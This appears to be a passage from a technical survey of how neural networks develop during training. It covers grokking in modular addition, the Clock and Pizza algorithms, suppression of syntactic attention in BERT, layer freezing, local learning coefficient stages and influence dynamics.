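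Without weight decay, the network did not grok within the run. Excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Weaker weight decay delayed grokking. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could also produce grokking, so some form of regularisation seems to matter more than weight decay in particular. These experiments link the circuit to the behaviour more firmly than timing alone could. But because weight decay acts on the whole network, the experiments cannot separate the effect of building the circuit from the effect of removing the memorised answers.

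The amount of training data also matters, because memorisation takes more capacity with each additional pair, while the circuit takes the same amount however many pairs there are. The network generalised without delay when trained on at least 60% of all pairs, but had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20%. Barez and colleagues credit Varma and colleagues (2023) with developing this into a theory of competing circuits that differ in efficiency. The theory predicted a new effect, later confirmed by experiments, called ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when trained further on too little data.

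Test accuracy can fall after cleanup. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a one-layer transformer of the same dimensions averaged 97% test accuracy in the grokking phase and 68% in a later phase, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) calls this decline anti-grokking.

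### What hindsight supplies

This is one of the best-supported matches between a training stage and a circuit. Researchers can write down the whole algorithm, predict the output scores from it, and delete exactly the part of the computation it describes. In a language model, they usually know only some of the heads in a circuit and roughly what those heads do. Test loss is also measured separately from the two progress measures, so their definitions did not guarantee the finding that the circuit developed before test loss fell.

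The measures do depend on the finished network, however. The key frequencies differ between seeds, and Nanda and colleagues identified them from the final weights before calculating either loss at earlier checkpoints. Nobody watching a run at epoch 5,000 would know which five frequencies to keep. (Looking back from the end state in this way causes wider problems with selection, which a later section covers.)

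As a partial remedy, Nanda and colleagues suggest calculating the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest. The resulting curves were broadly similar. This version does not require knowing the key frequencies in advance, but it still assumes that the network will solve the task with a few frequencies. It also does not predict when the transition will happen, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general threshold for doing so.

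### The Clock and the Pizza

Whether a network solves the task by adding angles depends on its architecture. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, which they call the Pizza. They call the angle-adding algorithm the Clock.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two input points instead of adding their angles. On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, the one that joins 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line closest to the midpoint. The two algorithms give different scores:

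Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is close to zero when the two numbers sit on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 both fall at the centre, although the sums differ. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One network reached 32.8% accuracy with a single circle and 91.4% with three. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

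The Clock algorithm has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. To test whether this difference decides which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed each head's normal attention with constant attention in varying proportions. Among networks with circular embeddings, those with mostly constant attention learned Pizzas and those with mostly normal attention learned Clocks, with a sharp boundary between the two. In wider networks, the boundary moved towards normal attention, so a mixture that gave a Clock in a narrow network could give a Pizza in a wide one.

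Many networks used neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, as did about 12% or less of the networks with two to four layers. These networks had deliberately altered attention, so the figures do not measure how often an ordinary transformer departs from the Clock. In the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the Clock.

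A progress measure built for one algorithm can therefore be misleading when applied to a network that uses another. Restricted loss as defined above would discard the part of a Pizza network's output that depends on a − b. A network without circular embeddings may have no key frequencies to keep. Zhong and colleagues compared networks after training, so their results don't show whether a Pizza circuit also forms before test accuracy rises.

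### Hidden progress without memorisation

Some features of grokking also appear when a network never sees the same example often enough to memorise it. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on fresh random examples at every step. Training and test loss were therefore practically the same, and the delay was a plateau in both, followed by a sudden drop.

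In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers and must copy the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. During the plateau, it had learned to copy the first number but not to compute the sums. Several other tasks also produced partial solutions. In multi-digit addition, for instance, the network first learned the final carry, which decides whether the answer has an extra leading 1.

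Gopalani and Hu also measured the share of attention that went to the correct positions:

attention progress = attention on the relevant inputs / total attention

This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. It increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Like restricted loss, the measure compares an unfinished network with a finished solution. But it relies less on hindsight, because anyone who knows the task can list the relevant inputs before training begins.

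To test whether attention was slowing the network's learning, they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. Increasing it tenfold shortened the plateau, and reducing it to a half or a fifth lengthened the plateau. They also gave a new network frozen embeddings and attention weights from a fully trained one. The remaining parts learned quickly, with no significant plateau. Supplying a trained MLP instead did not help. Singh and colleagues had used the same logic when they clamped parts of the induction circuit.

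These interventions give stronger causal evidence about attention than weight decay gives about the rotation circuit, because they change one specific part of the computation. The evidence from large models is weaker. Gopalani and Hu found that early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 tended to repeat tokens and had nearly parallel internal vectors at different positions, as the small networks did during their plateaus. In OLMo-2 7B, the average similarity between those vectors fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The large models thus shared a symptom with the small ones, but this does not show that attention was making hidden progress in them.

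### Forecasts that do not start from the finished circuit

A useful measure would predict the transition before test accuracy rises, and would not predict one in runs where the network never generalises. Several recent measures can be computed without knowing the circuit, but not all of them give advance warning. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) measures loops in the arrangement of the number embeddings and finds that they become more pronounced at the transition, not before it. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) proposes a ratio that signals the transition in modular addition, but the overall size of the weights, a much simpler quantity, gave a slightly earlier signal.

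Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, used only the network's outputs. They recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer on 100 training examples and fitted a simple linear model to how those probabilities changed over short windows. Their method raised an alarm when the fit became unusually poor. On new seeds, it raised an alarm before the transition in four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also in six of the 12 runs that did not grok. With another set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms.

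Longer warnings are possible in narrower settings. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports predicting the grokking time to within 20% for all ten seeds, on average 12,370 steps ahead. The method relies on an entropy measure approaching a threshold, which was 0.609 for modular arithmetic but 0.655 for combining permutations, so a user with a new task would not know which value to expect.

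The most demanding test is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint that scored forecasts on 466 grokking runs and limited false alarms to 5%. On handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. This warning disappeared when Howe altered training so that the size of the weights no longer tracked generalisation. On the algorithmic tasks, no forecaster stayed within the false-alarm limit, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their transitions. Another measure, which needed no labelled answers, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but raised false alarms in a test whose criteria Howe had fixed in advance.

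Howe had more success using knowledge of a circuit from earlier networks, which avoids the need to analyse the new network's final weights. In 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, a previous-token head appeared a median of 975 steps before induction and predicted when induction would emerge. Howe then applied the same prediction rule to ten new runs of a wider model, and the predicted interval contained the actual time of emergence in every run.

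Howe then designed a training language in which knowing the previous token was useful even without induction. In ten runs where induction could not form, previous-token heads appeared anyway, and the rule raised a false alarm every time. Changing the rule to also require an early improvement in copying removed all ten false alarms. In runs where induction formed, the combined rule still gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning.

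## Blocking syntax heads while BERT trains

Chen and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty that kept attention heads from specialising in links between grammatically related words. Earlier researchers had found such heads in finished models and shown that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. Those findings left open whether a model needs these heads to learn grammar.

Chen and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in the training text and trained BERT to predict them. This task does not explicitly involve grammar, so any grammatical pattern in the model's attention is a by-product of predicting words.

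### Reading a parse tree from attention

Linguists can draw a sentence as a tree in which every word except one depends on another word, its parent. In "The small dog chased cats", "The" and "small" depend on "dog", while "dog" and "cats" depend on "chased". Syntactic attention structure is the tendency of attention heads to specialise in such links. One head might connect adjectives with their nouns, and another verbs with their objects.

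Chen and colleagues measure this structure by treating each head as a simple parser:

1. For each word i, the head's guess at the parent is the word j with the strongest attention in either direction, that is, the j with the largest value of max(α_ij, α_ji), where α_ij is the attention from i to j.
2. For each type of grammatical link, they keep the head whose guesses best match the labelled parses.
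3. The score is the share of words whose parents these chosen heads find.

Four words in the example have a parent. If the chosen heads find every parent except that of "The", the unlabeled attachment score is 75%. Chen and colleagues calculated this score on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. Any head can contribute to it, so it tracks the structure rather than particular heads.

They tested grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with "These patients do respect himself". The model scores each sentence x by predicting every word from all the others:

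score(x) = Σ log P(x_i | the other words in x)

The model is correct on a BLiMP sentence pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. BLiMP uses only the model's output, so it is a separate measurement from the attachment score.

### Evidence from timing and from 25 finished models

In ordinary training, the attachment score jumped before BLiMP accuracy began to climb in all three seeds. Both changes were still abrupt when Chen and colleagues replaced the accuracy scores with continuous ones, and when they plotted the changes against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. In five runs from MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models, both changes happened within the first 20,000 steps, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first.

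However, among the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, which differ only in their seeds, the attachment score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy or with the loss. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that a correlation between structure and behaviour across many random starts supports a much stronger claim than one finished model can. The correlation could be missing here because grammar needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention and all 25 models have enough, so the remaining differences do not matter.

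The amount of training data may also affect when these heads appear. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found that heads specialised in syntactic relations emerge in BERT as the dataset grows. In their simplified, mathematically solvable model of attention, specialisation began abruptly at a certain amount of data. Early in an ordinary training run, every step uses new text, so the timing of a stage can reflect the amount of data, the number of updates or both.

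### A penalty on syntactic attention

To control the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_gap + λ Σ γ(i, j)

γ(i, j) = max α_ij + max α_ji

L_gap is the ordinary loss for filling gaps. The sum covers every pair of a word and one of its dependents, as identified by an automatic parser, and each maximum runs over all heads in all layers. With a positive λ, strong attention between related words raises the total loss, and the model can't avoid this by moving that attention to another head. A negative λ rewards such attention.

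The table shows averages over three seeds for each treatment. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the models were fine-tuned on them before the test.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 | BLiMP at 100,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 | GLUE at 100,000 | GLUE at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
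| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented both jumps and raised the loss. After 100,000 steps, the suppressed models gave the hidden token a geometric mean probability of about 13%, compared with 17% in ordinary models. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The scores support a somewhat weaker claim, because the suppressed models still did better than chance on BLiMP. The size of the gap at 300,000 steps is also uncertain, since the standard error is five percentage points for both groups.

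Promoting the structure throughout training raised the loss sharply and barely improved BLiMP accuracy. The model presumably attended more to grammatical relatives and less to other words that would have helped with the prediction. BLiMP accuracy in these runs began to climb before the attachment score had finished rising, as expected if grammar needs only a certain amount of the structure.

Suppression for only the first 3,000 steps lowered the loss slightly at 100,000 steps, but the advantage disappeared by 300,000. Chen and colleagues tried several durations and picked this one for its loss at 100,000 steps, so the small advantage is more likely to be due to chance. The effect on timing is more informative. Brief suppression made the jump in the attachment score earlier and larger. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump, and when suppression lasted long enough, the jump never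 occurred, even after the penalty ended.

Models did worst when the penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, during an abrupt improvement that the suppressed models went through on their own. Models released from the penalty well before or after this point did better on loss, GLUE and BLiMP. The pattern was the same when Chen and colleagues trained every model for 50,000 steps after its release, so differences in the time left to recover do not explain it.

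### The substitute strategy

The improvement at around 6,000 steps came well before the steep fall in the ordinary models' loss. Chen and colleagues attribute it to an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention. They hid one token in text segments of various lengths and found that the suppressed models improved first on the longest segments and later on shorter ones. The suppressed models' attention also depended less on distance, and the nearest words no longer received most of it. This suggests they relied more on the broad content of a passage than on local grammar. By 300,000 steps they had nearly caught up with the ordinary models on GLUE but not on BLiMP, so the alternative strategy seems to work better for many language tasks than for fine grammatical distinctions.

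The same evidence makes it harder to tell why the BLiMP scores were low. Grammatically related words are often neighbours, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. The models may have done badly on BLiMP because they used local context poorly, whether or not they lacked syntax heads. A useful control would penalise attention between unrelated words at the same distances, but Chen and colleagues report no such run.

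They acknowledge that the penalty could act on a related factor, but point out that BLiMP accuracy always jumped after the attachment score did, even when they shifted the timing of that first jump. This is good evidence that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention or on something closely tied to it.

The penalty can also miss grammatical information. Because it counts only the strongest head, it is no larger when ten heads attend weakly between two words than when one does. Information could also travel between the two words through a third. A low attachment score under the penalty therefore doesn't prove that the model has no grammatical links.

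### Interfering with syntax heads after training

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, intervened on the small version of GPT-2 after it had been trained. The model has four heads that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects. Timkey and Linzen forced all four to attend from the verb only to the second noun, then measured which continuation the model preferred. In "The flower by the bed is", for example, "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. Their score is 1 if the model predicts as if the subject were the only noun, and 0 if it predicts as if the other noun were. The intervention lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject.

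Timkey and Linzen also compared these heads with random sets of four other heads. If the syntax heads have a special role, random heads should have the larger effect in no more than 5% of simulations, the limit they set. Random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of simulations when the measure was the choice between two continuations, and in 3.5% when it covered every possible next word. Only the second measure supports a special role, and the evidence comes from 48 sentences of one type.

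One explanation is that other parts of GPT-2 carry the same information. Another is that the heads mattered only earlier in training. Timkey and Linzen could not test the second explanation because GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints. The BERT experiment makes it plausible, as does *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, where some heads in Pythia take over agreement from others during training.

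*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) also reports different results from intervening during training and intervening on saved checkpoints. The paper compares models' predictions with the time people take to read each word. The match improves early in training, then levels off or gets worse. In three of four sets of reading data, this turning point came close to the emergence of specialised heads, even when changes in batch size shifted both. Removing individual heads from saved checkpoints had mixed effects on the match, but suppressing the heads' formation during training reduced the later decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the formation of these heads changes what the model learns afterwards, which a test on one checkpoint could easily miss.

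### How long each layer must keep learning

Researchers can also interfere with training without choosing a structure in advance. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a four-layer transformer with about two million parameters on a puzzle called Alchemy. They froze one layer at a time and let the rest continue to learn.

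Each puzzle has eight stones at the corners of a cube, and potions that move a stone along an edge. The network reads examples of these moves and must name the result of a new one from 108 possible stones. In one version, the examples omit a pair of opposite potions. The known moves then connect the stones only within two separate halves of the cube, and the question asks about a missing potion, which leads from one half to the other. Accuracy is the product of three parts:

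P(correct) = P(in the puzzle) × P(right half, given in the puzzle) × P(right stone, given right half)

The network learned to choose among the eight stones in the puzzle by about epoch 100. It learned to pick the correct stone within the correct half by about epoch 240, but did not reliably choose the correct half until about epoch 320. This order arises because each stone has a reward value that changes by one level per move. The network used these values to find likely neighbours before it knew which half to choose.

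For the freezing experiments, Saha and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds, freezing one layer at a different epoch each time, in steps of ten. They measured the delay:

delay = completion epoch with the layer frozen − completion epoch in the ordinary run

A stage counted as complete once its accuracy reached 95% and stayed there for a few epochs. Freezing a transformer layer soon after the first stage delayed the later ones substantially and sometimes prevented them within the 1,000 epochs allowed. Freezing it later caused shorter delays and, after a certain point, no notable delay. Saha and colleagues call the period before that point the layer's plasticity window. Choosing the right half was more sensitive to early freezing than picking the right stone within it. Freezing the embedding layer had little effect on either.

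The average delays can be misleading because Saha and colleagues counted a failed run as a delay of up to 1,000 epochs. One failure among three seeds could produce an average of 333 epochs even if the other two runs had no delay. The ordinary runs used for comparison were also unusual, because only about 7% of runs completed the final stage across all the seeds and training settings tried for this version.

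Freezing a layer preserves what it has learned and blocks further changes. This can show that the layer must keep changing for a later stage to occur, but not which circuit has to form there. Saha and colleagues did not locate any circuits. The BERT penalty is more specific because it targets one kind of attention. Clamping, the method used on induction heads, supplies a finished part of the circuit instead of blocking its development.

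The order of the stages also flipped in some Alchemy experiments, though Saha and colleagues report no flip caused by freezing. In the hardest version, every example applied five potions in a row, and the network had to work out the effect of one. The middle stage was to narrow the answer to the four stones the potion could produce. In failed runs, accuracy within that group rose before the network could identify the group. Saha and colleagues suspect that these runs got stuck on the reward values, because their wrong answers all had plausible rewards.

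In the version with missing potions, the researchers reversed the order of the stages without retraining. They hid the reward value of the stone in the question when testing saved checkpoints, and accuracy at choosing the right half then stayed ahead of accuracy at picking the right stone. The weights were identical in both tests, so the order depended on which clues the network could use in each test.

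The timing of BERT's stages may also depend on which test is used. Accuracy on most of the 67 BLiMP tasks rose clearly when average accuracy began to climb, but accuracy on some fell when the syntax heads first appeared.

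## Stages found from the geometry of the loss

The experiments on induction, modular addition and grammar all began with a behaviour or circuit that researchers already had in mind. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead began by dividing a training run into stages using a single number, the local learning coefficient, and then looked for changes in the model that might explain each stage. Calculating the coefficient takes only checkpoints, data and a loss function, so this procedure could reveal a development that nobody had thought to test for.

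### How fast the good region shrinks

At a minimum of the loss, no small change to the weights makes the loss lower, but some changes barely raise it. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As the tolerance ε tightens, this volume shrinks. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so a low coefficient means that the region of good weights shrinks slowly.

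With a single weight w and a minimum at zero, the "volume" is just the length of an interval:

| Loss | Length at ε = 1 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.2 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2 | 0.2 | 1/4 |

The first two minima are regular, meaning that the loss has a positive second derivative there. The third is degenerate because its second derivative is zero. Making the valley a hundred times steeper shortens the interval but does not change how fast it shrinks, so the coefficient does not measure steepness. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient.

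When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their contributions to the coefficient add up. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has a coefficient of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, compared with 3/2 if all three terms were squares. A network with d weights at a regular minimum has a coefficient of d/2. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of weights that the solution uses, with weights that matter only a little counting for less, so researchers read it as the solution's effective complexity.

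### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced an estimate based on random samples of weights near a checkpoint w*:

λ̂(w*) = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The sampler chooses weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

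Here ℓ is the loss, nβ controls how strongly the samples favour low loss, and γ controls how strongly they stay near the checkpoint. The table above gives a quick check. With γ set to zero, the average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives the expected values, 1/2 and 1/4.

To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method that resembles training with added noise. Starting from the checkpoint, each step changes the weights by

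−(η/2)[nβ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance η

where η is the step size and the loss comes from a small batch of data. The first term moves the weights towards lower loss, and the second pulls them back to the checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues used these settings for their two models:

| Setting | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chains of samples | 20 | 10 |
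| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000, with the first 1,000 discarded |
| Step size η | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Pull towards the checkpoint γ | 100 | 13.3 |
| nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 |

The estimate explodes if the gradient term is too large, and the chain ends before the estimate has settled if the step size is too small. If the pull is too weak, the chain moves to a region of lower loss, and the estimate can become negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. Settings that work at the end of training may also fail at an earlier checkpoint, so Hoogland and colleagues checked a selection of both.

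### Why a plateau might mark a boundary

The reason for dividing training by this number comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It assigns a probability to every possible set and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, showed that the probability of a region of weights depends mainly on a quantity called its free energy:

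F ≈ nℓ + λ log n

where n is the number of examples seen, and ℓ and λ are the loss and the coefficient at the region's minimum. The learner concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy.

Suppose that one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. The two free energies are equal when

n / log n = (30 − 10) / (0.50 − 0.49) = 2,000

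which gives n ≈ 19,800. With less data than this, the learner prefers the simpler solution. With more data, the small advantage in loss outweighs the extra complexity, and the learner switches to the second solution. The switch can be abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy.

Hoogland and colleagues applied this picture to ordinary training by analogy. If a network also settles briefly near one solution before moving to another, its estimated coefficient should level off between the moves. They therefore fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or came closest to zero within a small tolerance. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the logarithmic scale and the tolerance. Once a researcher has fixed these, finding the boundaries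 requires no further judgement.

### Five stages in each of two small transformers

The language model had two attention-only layers and about three million parameters, an architecture chosen for comparison with the 2022 work on induction heads. After finding the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues tested the checkpoints with a range of measures and arrived at this interpretation:

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
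|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach the frequencies of two-token sequences |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form, and the coefficient falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | No specific change identified |

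For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with counts of how often one token followed another in the training data. For LM2, they set the model's position information to zero. This barely affected the loss until the boundary between LM1 and LM2, after which it increased the loss by a growing amount. They also measured how much better the model predicted the last token of 1,000 common sequences than a token at the same position in ordinary text. This comparison matters because a model that was only getting better at using context would improve on both.

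During LM2, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream. Neither their attention patterns nor the model's predictions showed any sign of induction yet. A circuit may therefore start to form in an earlier stage than the one in which it becomes measurable.

The second model was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, trained on linear regression. Each input contained several pairs (x, y), generated by a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the model had to predict y for a new x. The rule changed with every input, so the model had to infer it from the pairs in that input.

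During the first 1,000 steps (LR1), the model learned to answer zero, which is the best guess without using the context. It learned to use the context between steps 1,000 and 40,000 (LR2). In the next two stages, which lasted until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, fell to zero, and the coefficient dropped sharply. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that these changes are connected, since the output no longer depends on many of the weights. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

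The loss curve clearly shows two of the four boundaries in the regression model. Standard curvature measures, based on the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), show only one. One reason is that the Hessian cannot distinguish between kinds of degeneracy. For example, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a minimum at the origin, where the Hessian is zero, but their learning coefficients there are 1/2 and 1/4.

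Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds for each model. The first four language-model stages appeared in every run, although LM5 split into two further stages in three of them. All five regression stages appeared in every run. This is good evidence that the shape of the curve comes from the training recipe rather than from chance in one run. It is weaker evidence for the interpretations of the stages, which come from detailed tests of one run of each model.

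Researchers also have some freedom in how they interpret the stages. LM2 covers a sevenfold increase in the number of steps, early in training when almost everything about a model is changing, so a researcher who tries enough measures is likely to find one that changes during it. The match with induction is more convincing because the measures came from earlier work. However, the induction circuit forms over two stages, and nobody has explained why the coefficient falls in the first.

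The paper's title became more cautious before publication. The first version appeared in 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, and a later revision was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. In the final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Hoogland and colleagues replaced "drives" with "and" and described the evidence as suggestive in the abstract. The experiments show that changes in degeneracy roughly coincide with changes in the model, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

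### A separate coefficient for each head

One number for a whole network can show when something changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) adapts the estimate in two ways, using the same kind of two-layer language model. In the weight-refined version, the sampler changes only the weights of one head. In the data-refined version, it calculates the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

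The weight-refined curves of different heads began alike and then separated. Automatic clustering based only on these curves grouped the heads in a way that matched the types identified from attention patterns and ablations. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients performed tasks that a short rule can describe, such as induction or matching brackets. Heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent.

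The data-refined version led to a testable prediction. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each head and looking at the predictions that worsened most. For the head with the higher code coefficient, these examples contained more punctuation and special characters. This test is stronger than interpreting a curve afterwards, though it relies on selected examples.

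The same approach led Wang and colleagues to a new circuit. A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams, but more complex ones may need heads in different layers to work together. To see what happened to the simple ones, they calculated each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer model. During LM3, the values for the first layer's multigram heads began to fall while those in the second layer rose. They inferred that the first-layer heads were losing simple sequences they had memorised and starting to pass information to the second layer.

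They checked this with other methods. Removing one first-layer head at step 8,500 damaged one set of multigrams, but removing it at the end of training mainly damaged bracket matching, the speciality of one second-layer head. They then replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with an average, but only in the input to that second-layer head. This began to raise the loss on sentences with nested brackets and quotation marks at about the time they had predicted. By the end of training, it had little effect on sentences with a single pair of brackets.

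These interventions are good evidence that the bracket-matching head came to depend on the first layer. The evidence for a wider multigram circuit is weaker. It comes mostly from a score that compares the weights of pairs of heads. During LM4, this score rose between the multigram heads in the first layer and those in the second. The score shows that one head can read what another writes, but not that the model uses the connection.

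### Examples that help at first and later do harm

If a network passes through different solutions, the same training example may have different effects at different times. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, study this by estimating how much extra weight on one training example would change the loss on another. They sample weights around a checkpoint, as for the local learning coefficient, and calculate

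influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

where ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the losses on the two examples and Cov is their covariance across the samples. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the influence is negative, which means that training more on i should help with j.

Singular learning theory predicts how this quantity should behave when a Bayesian learner moves between two solutions, U and V. Suppose a share π of the probability is on U. The covariance is then the average covariance within the two solutions plus

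π(1 − π) × (difference in ℓ_i between U and V) × (difference in ℓ_j between U and V)

The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 halfway through the transition but only about 0.01 when 99% of the probability is on one solution. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the solutions differ most. Influence can also change sign, because the covariance within U may differ from the covariance within V.

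Lee and colleagues first tested this in a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Training on the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows during the first stage and hindered it during the second. Influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction. Retraining without the dog example produced a similar pattern in the losses. They also tried removing an example only for short periods, and the loss changed most when the removal coincided with the example's peak influence.

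Researchers studying language models from the Pythia family grouped tokens by role and averaged the influence between groups. The influence among tokens that complete a repeated pattern began to change around step 128, strengthened over roughly the next 30,000 steps and then declined. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but the effect soon reversed as the models learned to tell them apart.

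Lee and colleagues also intervened in the training of a small language model by giving extra weight to induction patterns. This sped up the formation of induction heads much more when they did it just as the induction circuit began to form than when they did it earlier. The result agrees with what Chen, Cheng and colleagues later found when they selected training text for induction.

These retraining experiments support the claim that the timing of data matters, but they offer less support for the Bayesian explanation. In the linear network, Lee and colleagues derived the changes in influence from the equations of training, and an older measure of influence that does not sample weights also showed them. A theory without Bayesian transitions could therefore make the same predictions, at least in that network.

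### From loss to regret

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. They replace the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the reward that the current policy earns. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) Under certain conditions, which hold for instance when actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy, they prove a free energy formula of the same form:

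F ≈ n × regret + λ log n

The theory predicts that learning moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. To test this, the researchers trained a network to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese.

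Elliott and colleagues identified these phases from the policy itself, by measuring its distance from an ideal version of each phase. The coefficient was therefore a separate measurement, and it rose steeply as regret fell:

| Phase | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Towards the corner | 126 | 47 |
| Towards the cheese | 329 | 85 |

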